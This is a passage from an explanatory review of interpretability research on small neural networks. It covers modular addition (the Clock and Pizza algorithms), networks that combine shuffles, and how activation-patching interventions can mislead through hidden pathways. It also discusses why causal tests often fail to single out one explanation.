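Each of the constant-attention network's three main circles had a companion circle in the embeddings, which the network hardly used. Numbers that were nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its companion, so the companions could have compensated for the Pizza algorithm's weakness. But the network reached only 16.7% accuracy with the companions alone, compared with 99.7% with the main three, according to a footnote (the main text's 91.4% comes from keeping the six largest principal components). Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions helped early in training and then became mostly redundant.

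Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and some appeared to combine both. But the analysis covered only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

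### One account for both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if the sum of two digits is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 3.

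An exact version of this method requires a modulus with suitable factors, which a prime such as 67 lacks. But a unit can still group numbers approximately. For a unit with frequency 11 modulo 67, numbers 6 apart have almost the same cosine, because 6 × 11 is 66, just short of the 67 that makes a full turn. Such a unit narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Units with other frequencies give different sets, and the correct answer is the number that all the sets share.

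This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if m frequencies are chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit leads all the others by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger needs only six. In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

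Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, such as the modulo-23 network of He and colleagues, used every possible frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

They also tested the account by intervention, replacing each hidden unit's value before the ReLU with a fitted wave of the simple form that Exoo and colleagues found, the sum of a cosine wave in a and a cosine wave in b. In MLP networks with up to four layers, the replacements preserved perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, simple waves worked well in the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a+b.

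These results support the description of the units, but they don't distinguish between the Clock and the Pizza, because both count as versions of the general algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare this algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways. This description leaves out details needed to explain how the network gets from the angles of a and b to the angle of a+b.

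*On the geometry and topology of representations*, from many of the same researchers, makes a stronger claim: that networks with ordinary attention and constant attention use the same algorithm. The argument starts from the fitted waves. Suppose a unit holds cos(a+φ) + cos(b+φ) before the ReLU, with the same shift φ for both numbers. This equals

(cos a + cos b) cos φ − (sin a + sin b) sin φ

so the unit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, or twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts for a and b were unrelated, the units would instead preserve the two numbers' positions on the circle separately.

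The researchers trained 703 networks of each type and found that the shifts usually matched in both types of transformer. They also applied PCA to the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the units at one frequency, two components explained over 99% of the variance in their activations before the ReLU, and the points filled a disc even in the supposed Clock.

This is compatible with the products that Nanda and colleagues found. They fitted the MLP's activations after the ReLU, and the ReLU itself can create products. If a unit's input to the ReLU is cos a + cos b, its output includes the term 0.27 cos(a+b), even though the two cosines were only added before the ReLU. Finding cos(a+b) in the MLP's activations therefore doesn't show that attention did the multiplication.

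But the case for a single algorithm is weaker than the disc suggests. The analysis is mostly observational, and Lampinen and colleagues showed with sums modulo 2 that a small share of the variance can matter a great deal. In the networks with ordinary attention, some units also hold a wave in a+b before the ReLU, so attention does some of the multiplication there. An ablation could measure how much this contributes by removing everything outside the disc and checking whether the correct logits then depend more on the distance between a and b.

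On average, the gradient test also still separates the two types of transformer. The paper compares distributions using a measure that is 0 when they are identical. The difference between the two types was only about 0.02 to 0.03 for the shifts, but 0.78 for gradient symmetry. The paper labels the latter difference very strong in a table, but concludes in the text that the two types are very close under all the measures. Neither gradient symmetry nor dependence on distance classifies every network correctly. The evidence fits a difference of degree, in which both types rely heavily on the midpoint and ordinary attention adds a variable amount of multiplication.

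Researchers haven't settled on the unified account. In its review of related work, *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) still treats the Clock and the Pizza as two typical algorithms, with mixtures in between, and presents the approximate remainder method as a claim. Nguyen calls the method in the modular multiplication network a "Discrete-Log Clock". Follow-up experiments found a similar pattern of frequencies for ten prime moduli and in about 80% of the training runs for modulus 113. But Nguyen reports no ablations or gradient tests, so the Discrete-Log Clock is still a hypothesis about how the network combines its angles.

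One could also test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create many variants of each network's algorithm by changing parts of the network that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether the hidden activations of one network's variants are closer to their own original than to the other network. They tried this on a task of recognising permutations, using 100 variants of each of six hand-written algorithms, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them. The method separated the algorithms well, with an average score of 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. Sun and Toneva didn't test the Clock and the Pizza, where the disc that both types share might make the comparison harder.

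### Networks that combine shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a larger family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, subject to a few conditions, including that every element can be undone. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

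Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. In it, the network maps the elements a and b to matrices and multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined element. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate c's matrix and uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as c's logit. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(a+b−c), so the algorithm is the same as the Clock.

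A shuffle can be written as a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. In this case, the trace counts the cards that return to their original places after combining a and b and undoing c. The correct candidate returns all five, so it gets the highest score. (The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found are a more compact, 4-by-4 version, which subtracts 1 from every trace.)

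They supported this account with four kinds of evidence from a network with one hidden layer:

- **Outputs:** The trace, together with whether a shuffle is even or odd (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps), explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only these two patterns reduced the loss by 70%.
- **Weights:** The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4-by-4 matrix and one for even or odd.
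- **Activations:** The entries of the combined matrix could be extracted from the hidden layer.
- **Ablations:** Removing the predicted components destroyed the network's performance, and removing the rest did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same experiment and concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices. They explain its computation using cosets, which here can be sets such as "all the shuffles that move card 5 to place 1".

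One of their examples is a hidden unit that checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set. Suppose b comes first and moves card 5 to some place. Then a has to move the card in that place to place 1. The unit adds a number that depends on b to a number that depends on a:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if b moves card 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
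| Number added if a moves the card in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both numbers refer to the same place, they cancel. If b moves card 5 to place 2 but a moves the card in place 4 to place 1, the total is −2 − 2 = −4. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Both activations are 0 only when the combined shuffle moves card 5 to place 1. There are 25 such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, and together they identify the shuffle.

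The evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account. If the output layer scores each candidate by how many cards it puts in the same places as the combined shuffle, the score is the trace of the 5-by-5 matrix, so both accounts predict the same logits. An embedding that records where each card goes contains the entries of the matrix, so the weights occupy the same dimensions. Removing those dimensions would therefore ruin the network's performance under either account. The result of each check is an entry of the combined matrix, so a linear readout can recover that matrix from the hidden layer even though the network never multiplied any matrices.

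Stander and colleagues found the difference by looking at single units before the ReLU. In one unit, the contribution from a shuffle was nearly constant within each coset of a group of 20 shuffles. Almost every other unit also took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of one group or another. The matrix account does not predict this. Stander and colleagues then tested their proposed circuit's properties with causal experiments inspired by the methods of Geiger and colleagues.

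Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the accounts in both papers incomplete. They report that the networks learn to be equivariant in each input, meaning that a change to one input produces a matching change in the output. In modular addition, for example, increasing a by 1 should shift every logit by one place. The Clock formula has this property, but the Pizza formula lacks it at any single frequency because changing a alone also changes its distance from b.

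Wu and colleagues discuss the merits and limits of causal interventions on these networks. They tested their own explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy from the weights, without running every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guaranteed minimum is low or the proof fails. For shuffles of five cards, running all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is useful mainly as a test of the explanation.

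## When does an intervention give a misleading answer?

Swapping activations can give a misleading answer when no ordinary input would produce the altered state. The later layers then receive combinations of activation values that never occurred in training, and the output may reflect how those layers react to them instead of how the network normally calculates.

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, for example, can be placed on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Copying only the first coordinate from 0 (the donor) to 1 (the base) gives (1, 1), which lies off the circle and represents no number. If the output layer compares this point with every candidate, as in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, 0 and 1 tie with a logit of 1 each. With 0 as the base and 1 as the donor, the result is (0, 0) and all four candidates tie. Of the 12 ordered pairs of different numbers,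 only four give a point that represents a number, and two of those leave the base unchanged.

### How patching leaves the natural distribution

A network's natural distribution is the set of activations it produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that patching single coordinates can produce activations outside almost any natural distribution. Their simplest case is a filled disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of a donor at (r, 0) into a base at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

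The general proof supposes that patching never leaves the set of natural activations. Given a value for each coordinate that occurs in at least one natural activation, we can start with an activation that has the right first coordinate, patch in the second coordinate from an activation that has the right second one, and continue through the last. Every step stays inside the set, so the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. If the set is also convex (it has no gaps or dents), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

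Patching is safe only if the coordinates vary independently. In the three-unit adder they don't, because the second unit always equals the first plus the third. On the input (1, 2, 4), patching the first unit from 3 to 8 gives the hidden activations (8, 7, 4), which no input produces. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before swapping, but the rotated coordinates must also vary independently. The proof establishes only that some swaps produce activations outside the natural distribution, not how many do or how far outside they fall.

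Grant and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of intervention move language models' activations from natural ones. One added the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaced activations with approximate reconstructions built from a set of learned features, and the third was a version of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to form another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

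### Harmless changes and hidden pathways

An unnatural activation does not make an intervention misleading if whatever is unnatural about it has no effect on the later layers. If a layer multiplies its input h by weights W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then adding v doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. In the twin adder, the state (8, 7, 4) is harmless because the output weight on the second unit is zero, so the output of 12 correctly reflects how the twin adds its first and third units.

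A harmful change switches on a hidden pathway, meaning units or directions that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output once something activates them. Grant and colleagues give an example with four incoming numbers, h₁ to h₄, and three ReLU units:

- The first unit computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- The second unit computes h₂ − 0.5.
- The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

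The network adds up the three activations and answers A if the total is positive and B if it is zero. There are two ordinary activations for each answer. To change the answer from B to A, the experimenter subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B example.

| Incoming activation | Units after the ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|
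| First A example, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B example, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B example, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B example, altered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, altered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered examples give the answer A, so the intervention appears to succeed in both cases. But the first works entirely through the third unit, which is inactive on all four ordinary activations. The second works through the first unit, which the network also uses to produce A from an ordinary activation.

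As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two A examples. The third unit became inactive and the total dropped to 0. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural part caused the change. The check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A examples, and the network doesn't answer A there either. The same check would also undo the second success, which didn't need the hidden pathway.

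A hidden pathway can also affect the answer in only some contexts. In an extended version of the network, A's score is the first unit plus the second plus half the third, B's score is always 0.25, and a tie between them goes to A. A third answer, C, has a score equal to the third unit plus a context value minus 1. For the first altered example, A scores 0.25 and C scores the context value minus 0.5. The network answers A if the context is 0, as the experimenter wanted, but if the context is 1 it answers C, which scores 0.5. Without the intervention, the network would answer C only if the context exceeded 1.25.

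Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being made. The first altered example is evidence that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but not that the network ordinarily reaches A that way.

### The subspace illusion

Searching for directions makes hidden pathways easier to find by accident. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how a patch along one direction can produce exactly the predicted output using a unit that is always 0 on ordinary inputs. For a single direction v of length 1, the formula for a distributed interchange intervention simplifies to

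h′ = h_b + (p_d − p_b)v

where h_b is the base activation, and p_b and p_d are the amounts of v in the base and donor activations. The patch can work only if v differs between the two inputs and also affects the output. A direction can get these two properties from different sources. Suppose that

v = (u + w)/√2

where u varies with the input but later layers ignore it, and w affects the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call u disconnected and w dormant. If the donor and base differ by Δ along u, then p_d − p_b is Δ/√2 and the patch adds (Δ/2)(u + w). Later layers ignore the part along u, which leaves Δ/2 along w. Patching u alone would change nothing downstream, and patching w alone would have no difference to transfer.

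Their small network copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, with output weights of 0, 2 and 1. If the base is 1 and the donor is 5, different patches give these results:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

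The last patch looks as successful as replacing the third unit, which carries x in ordinary runs. But replacing both units that the direction mixes has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later components (for the residual stream, the part that has no effect on three heads that copy the name). The middle column gives the reduction in the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A figure above 100% means the wrong name took the lead on average.

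| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. By the same reasoning, the MLP in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has at least 384 such dimensions. An MLP's hidden units also vary with almost anything in the residual stream, and its output weights can write in almost any direction, whether or not the network uses that ability.

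### Illusion or ordinary representation?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Ordinary inputs rarely make activations vary only along directions that affect the next layer, so even a faithful description of a variable will usually include a part that has no effect there. They therefore see these cases as examples of how networks spread information over several units.

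In their main argument, they apply the test of Makelov and colleagues to the third unit of the small network, which carries x in ordinary runs. The output depends on the hidden layer only along (0, 2, 1). Removing the component that doesn't affect the output shrinks the unit's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the correct unit.

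This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.447. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the correct unit look worse, but in this network it restores the full effect. The test still can't distinguish the two candidates, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output is one number that depends on a single direction, so removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns both candidates into that direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct unit. The test therefore can't identify the correct unit in this network with or without rescaling, although it can be more informative for an MLP that outputs 768 numbers.

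Wu and colleagues also describe the same network in rotated coordinates, where the three units contribute x, −x and x to the output. The supposedly misleading direction is one of three that carry x, and its effect normally cancels against another. Patching it from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

Patching even a single unit can mislead if another unit normally cancels its effect. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂. The base activations (1, 1, 1, 1) give an output of 1, and the donor activations (3, 3, −1, −1) give −1. Replacing only the base's h₂ with the donor's gives 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. This matches the donor's output, even though h₁ and h₂ cancel whenever the network runs without patching. Grant and colleagues think such precise cancellation is unlikely in practice.

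The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as roughly a 50% reduction in the lead, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

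No experiment on the small network can distinguish "unused" from "used but cancelled", since both describe the same calculation in different coordinates. For GPT-2, the better evidence is that Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is weak evidence of what the MLP learned. They admit that their view treats an MLP as a natural unit of explanation, and that they have no general definition of the true explanation.

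### Testing for harm after the intervention

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether measuring how far an altered activation lies from the natural distribution can identify harmful changes. They used a two-layer network that sorts inputs into ten classes using two correlated quantities. To this network they added silent units and a dormant pathway like the one Makelov and colleagues described. They could then switch off these additions to see which interventions had depended on them.

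Liu and Chen compared three distance measures with two tests of how the change affects the rest of the network. The first test, proposed by Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the altered activation to other natural activations and checks whether their outputs change. The second, Liu and Chen's own, records the range of every later unit in ordinary runs with the same output. It then reruns the intervention while holding those units within their ranges, and measures how much support for the answer disappears.

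In the earlier example with three ReLU units, the third unit is always 0 for an ordinary A. Holding it at 0 removes all the support for A in the first altered example, so the test flags that intervention. In the second altered example, the first unit's activation of 0.25 is within its ordinary range, so the total doesn't change.

Liu and Chen set each method to catch 90% of the harmful interventions and counted how many harmless ones it flagged. They separately measured how often each method ranked a success that depended on an added pathway above one that didn't. Guessing would score 50% on this second measure.

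| Method | Harmless changes flagged | Correct ranking among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 94.8% | 59% |
| Distance adjusted for how activations vary together | 99.6% | 75% |
| Distance from the local shape of the natural distribution | 93.2% | 62% |
| Adding the unnatural part to other activations | 4.0% | 87% |
| Holding later units within their ordinary ranges | 0.0% | 94% |

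The distances fail because they also include differences that don't affect later layers. In the network that copies x, setting the first unit to 1,000 produces a very distant activation but doesn't change the output. The state (3, 2, 1) is much closer, but it switches on the dormant unit.

The 0.0% figure was guaranteed, because a change that later layers do not use cannot alter any later unit. Holding an added silent unit at 0 is also almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to decide which interventions were harmful. The 94% figure is more informative, but it still comes from pathways that favor the test.

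In four language models, distance was still a poor guide to which successful interventions were misleading. The test on later units worked well when an added pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, but detecting pathways that keep every unit within its range and produce only an unusual combination remains an unsolved problem. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their ranges, but this figure would not include those that relied on unusual combinations of units within their ranges.

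### What the remedies cost

The simplest precaution is to choose a donor input close to the base input, which limits the interaction between parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a large interaction as a warning that a patching result depends on the chosen inputs. But similar inputs can lack the contrast an experiment needs, as happened with the matched column sums in the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues.

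Intervention would sometimes be pointless if every altered state had to be natural. The original adder and its twin differ only on unnatural hidden states, such as (0, 7, 4), so an experiment that uses only natural states can't tell the two adders apart.

Researchers can allow interventions to produce unnatural activations and report how unusual they are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Gemma 3, a language model. After the interventions, activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the 0.90 to 1.11 range of length ratios for most pairs of natural activations. The same interventions at a neighbouring position disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the output. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect at the first position, but the comparison can't rule out a hidden pathway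 there.

Automatic warnings about misleading interventions can be wrong. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags an activation if its distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation, exceeds 2. It then labels the change harmful if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. For a component with 64 numbers that follow the bell-shaped distribution the library assumes, a typical natural activation has a distance of about 8, so this threshold would flag almost every natural activation. Even combined with effect size, distance doesn't reliably identify harmful changes. Patching the twin's first unit creates an unnatural state and has a large effect, but it works through the calculation the twin ordinarily uses.

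Grant and colleagues suggest training the alignment map to produce more natural activations. If a swap should leave a network with i+j = 9 and k = 3, their method pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with those values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The maps also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on.

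This training needs examples with the right combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate them for their experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model because the existing data contained few. The average can also be unnatural. If the proposed variable is whether a number modulo 4 is even, the average of 0 and 2 on the circle is (0, 0), which represents neither number. The method reduces both harmless and harmful differences. Grant and colleagues warn that a small remaining difference can still activate a hidden pathway.

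Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers while distributed alignment search looked for a direction. They tested this on GPT-2 small's choice between "he" and "she", after adding hidden pathways that pushed single units outside their ranges. Without the penalty, 98.5–100% of successful swaps relied mainly on those pathways. With it, the share fell to 4.5–4.7%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the directions that the model normally uses, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the added pathways.

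Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch at that position, and checking how any direction gets its effect. This locates the effect less precisely, because the stream combines the work of many heads and MLPs. Holding later units within their ordinary ranges checks a patch more directly, but it takes extra runs, and other parts of the network may compensate for a restricted unit, which distorts the result.

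Testing an intervention in every possible context can sometimes be feasible for a small arithmetic network, although Grant and colleagues consider such exhaustive testing infeasible. For addition modulo 59, swapping one part between every ordered pair of inputs takes about 12 million short runs. Researchers can also record the exact range of every unit over all inputs instead of estimating it from a sample. Five-digit addition still requires sampling, which could miss a rare chain of carries, and a hidden pathway may change the answer only in such a case.

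## Do causal tests single out one explanation?

Even when an intervention avoids every hidden pathway, its results can fit more than one explanation. In the dispute over networks that combine shuffles, for example, most of the early evidence fitted both matrix multiplication and cosets. To find out how common this is, researchers need a network small enough that they can list and test every candidate explanation.

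### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on XOR. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so it is the same as addition modulo 2. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two orders:

- **Circuit first:** They ran every possible subset of the units and connections as a network of its own and kept the subsets that still computed XOR. They then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that each remaining unit could stand for.
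- **Algorithm first:** They wrote down ways of building XOR from simpler gates, then used interchange interventions to look for units that could hold the intermediate results.

The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 possible readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

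The first total is weaker evidence than the second, because a reading in the first search only has to fit the activations that the circuit produces on ordinary inputs. An even smaller network shows why this matters. Its hidden units are A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(2x + 2y − 1), its output is 3A − 2B, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs x and y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
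| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A stands for OR if we put its cutoff between 0 and 1, and for AND if we put it between 1 and 2. The same is true of B. The recorded activations therefore fit two readings. In one, A is OR, B is AND, and the output is "A and not B". In the other, A is AND, B is OR, and the output is "B and not A".

One swap distinguishes the two readings. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor, patching A gives A = 2 and B = 0, so the output is 6, which counts as 1. The first reading correctly predicts 1, because OR is now true and AND is still false, while the second predicts 0. The first reading also passes every other swap among the four inputs. The circuit-first search doesn't include a test like this, and many of the 45,543 readings might fail one.

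But swaps don't always leave only one explanation. We can also say that A and B together hold the number of ones, and that the network outputs 1 if this number is 1. Swapping both units always produces the donor's answer, as this explanation predicts, so this explanation passes too.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their XOR networks from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first totals are lower bounds, because the search skipped the circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. A larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

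In networks with hidden layers of three units, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, and showed no statistically significant change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more to compute should use its activations more efficiently and may have a smaller part available for each task. The result is consistent with that reasoning, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

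### When do two explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two explanations can therefore count as incompatible even when both are true. In the small XOR network, "A and B together hold the number of ones" gives less detail than "A is OR and B is AND", but doesn't contradict it. A network with two hidden layers could also compute OR in the first and pass it to the second. A swap would then work in either layer, and both locations would be correct. The totals don't show how many explanations differ only in these ways.

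Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which differences are always harmless. They assume that each variable of an algorithm has its own block of coordinates. Any reversible change of coordinates within a block then leaves every explanation built on those blocks intact, and so does reordering the coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block goes. For example, if a block holds the cosine and sine of a digit's angle, rotating the two together doesn't change which digit the block represents.

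Two mappings that differ only inside a block are the same explanation in different coordinates. Any other reversible change breaks at least one explanation. Suppose that two bits, x₁ and x₂, each have their own block, and we describe the same state by x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ instead. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first, instead of fixing a coordinate at a constant value. We also need both coordinates to work out x₁. Mappings related in this way therefore make different claims about where x₁ is.

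Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each one lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants to change an output, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a network computes OR before AND, because the answer depends on the explanation.

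For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and in checking it against several criteria.

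### A map that can match any algorithm

The 159 mappings of Méloux and colleagues all assign variables to whole units. Researchers often allow more flexible alignment maps, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without any restriction, the swap test becomes empty. Every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This is true of sums of whole numbers.
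- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The idea of the proof is to hide a table of correct results inside the map. Suppose that a network adds i, j and k, and that its hidden layer still contains all three digits. Someone proposes that it adds j and k first and then adds i. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the donor, swapping j+k should give 1 + 11 = 12. We can construct a map that produces this result:

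1. Translate each ordinary activation into new coordinates, and write a code for the whole input into every coordinate. The base has the code 123 and the donor has 456. One coordinate stands for j+k, so 456 in that coordinate means 11. Another coordinate is spare.
2. Swap the coordinate for j+k. It now holds 456, while the spare one still holds 123. No ordinary input has two different codes, so we can choose which activation this combination translates back into.
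3. Choose any unused activation that makes the network answer 12. There will always be one, because a small enough change to an activation that gives 12 still gives 12. This leaves a whole region to choose from, and the ordinary inputs can't fill it.

We can do the same for every other pair of inputs, and for an algorithm that starts with i+k. The network only needs to be able to output 12, because the map computes everything else.

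The second condition does exclude some explanations. The original three-unit adder has the same activations, (3, 7, 4), on inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4), but j+k is 6 on the first input and 5 on the second. No map, however flexible, can recover j+k from those activations. The condition can therefore rule out an algorithm when the network discards information that the algorithm needs.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples can find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore repeats the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. The network has three layers of 16 hidden units. The experiment uses three kinds of map. The first assigns variables to whole units, the second to directions found by a linear map like the rotation in the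 original study, and the third to coordinates found by a reversible neural network.

With the linear map, scores for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the reversible network, they were close to perfect in every layer. A researcher would therefore conclude from the linear map that the two results are no longer separate by the third layer, but from the reversible network that they still are. Scores for the algorithm that keeps the first object's identity stayed at about 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the layers do contain the identity, so the maps may have been too small to extract it.

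The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on the first layer of an untrained network. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. In the original study, linear searches on small untrained networks scored no better than chance. A high score with a flexible map therefore means little unless the same kind of map scores much lower on untrained networks, just as probe scores should be compared with scores on random weights.

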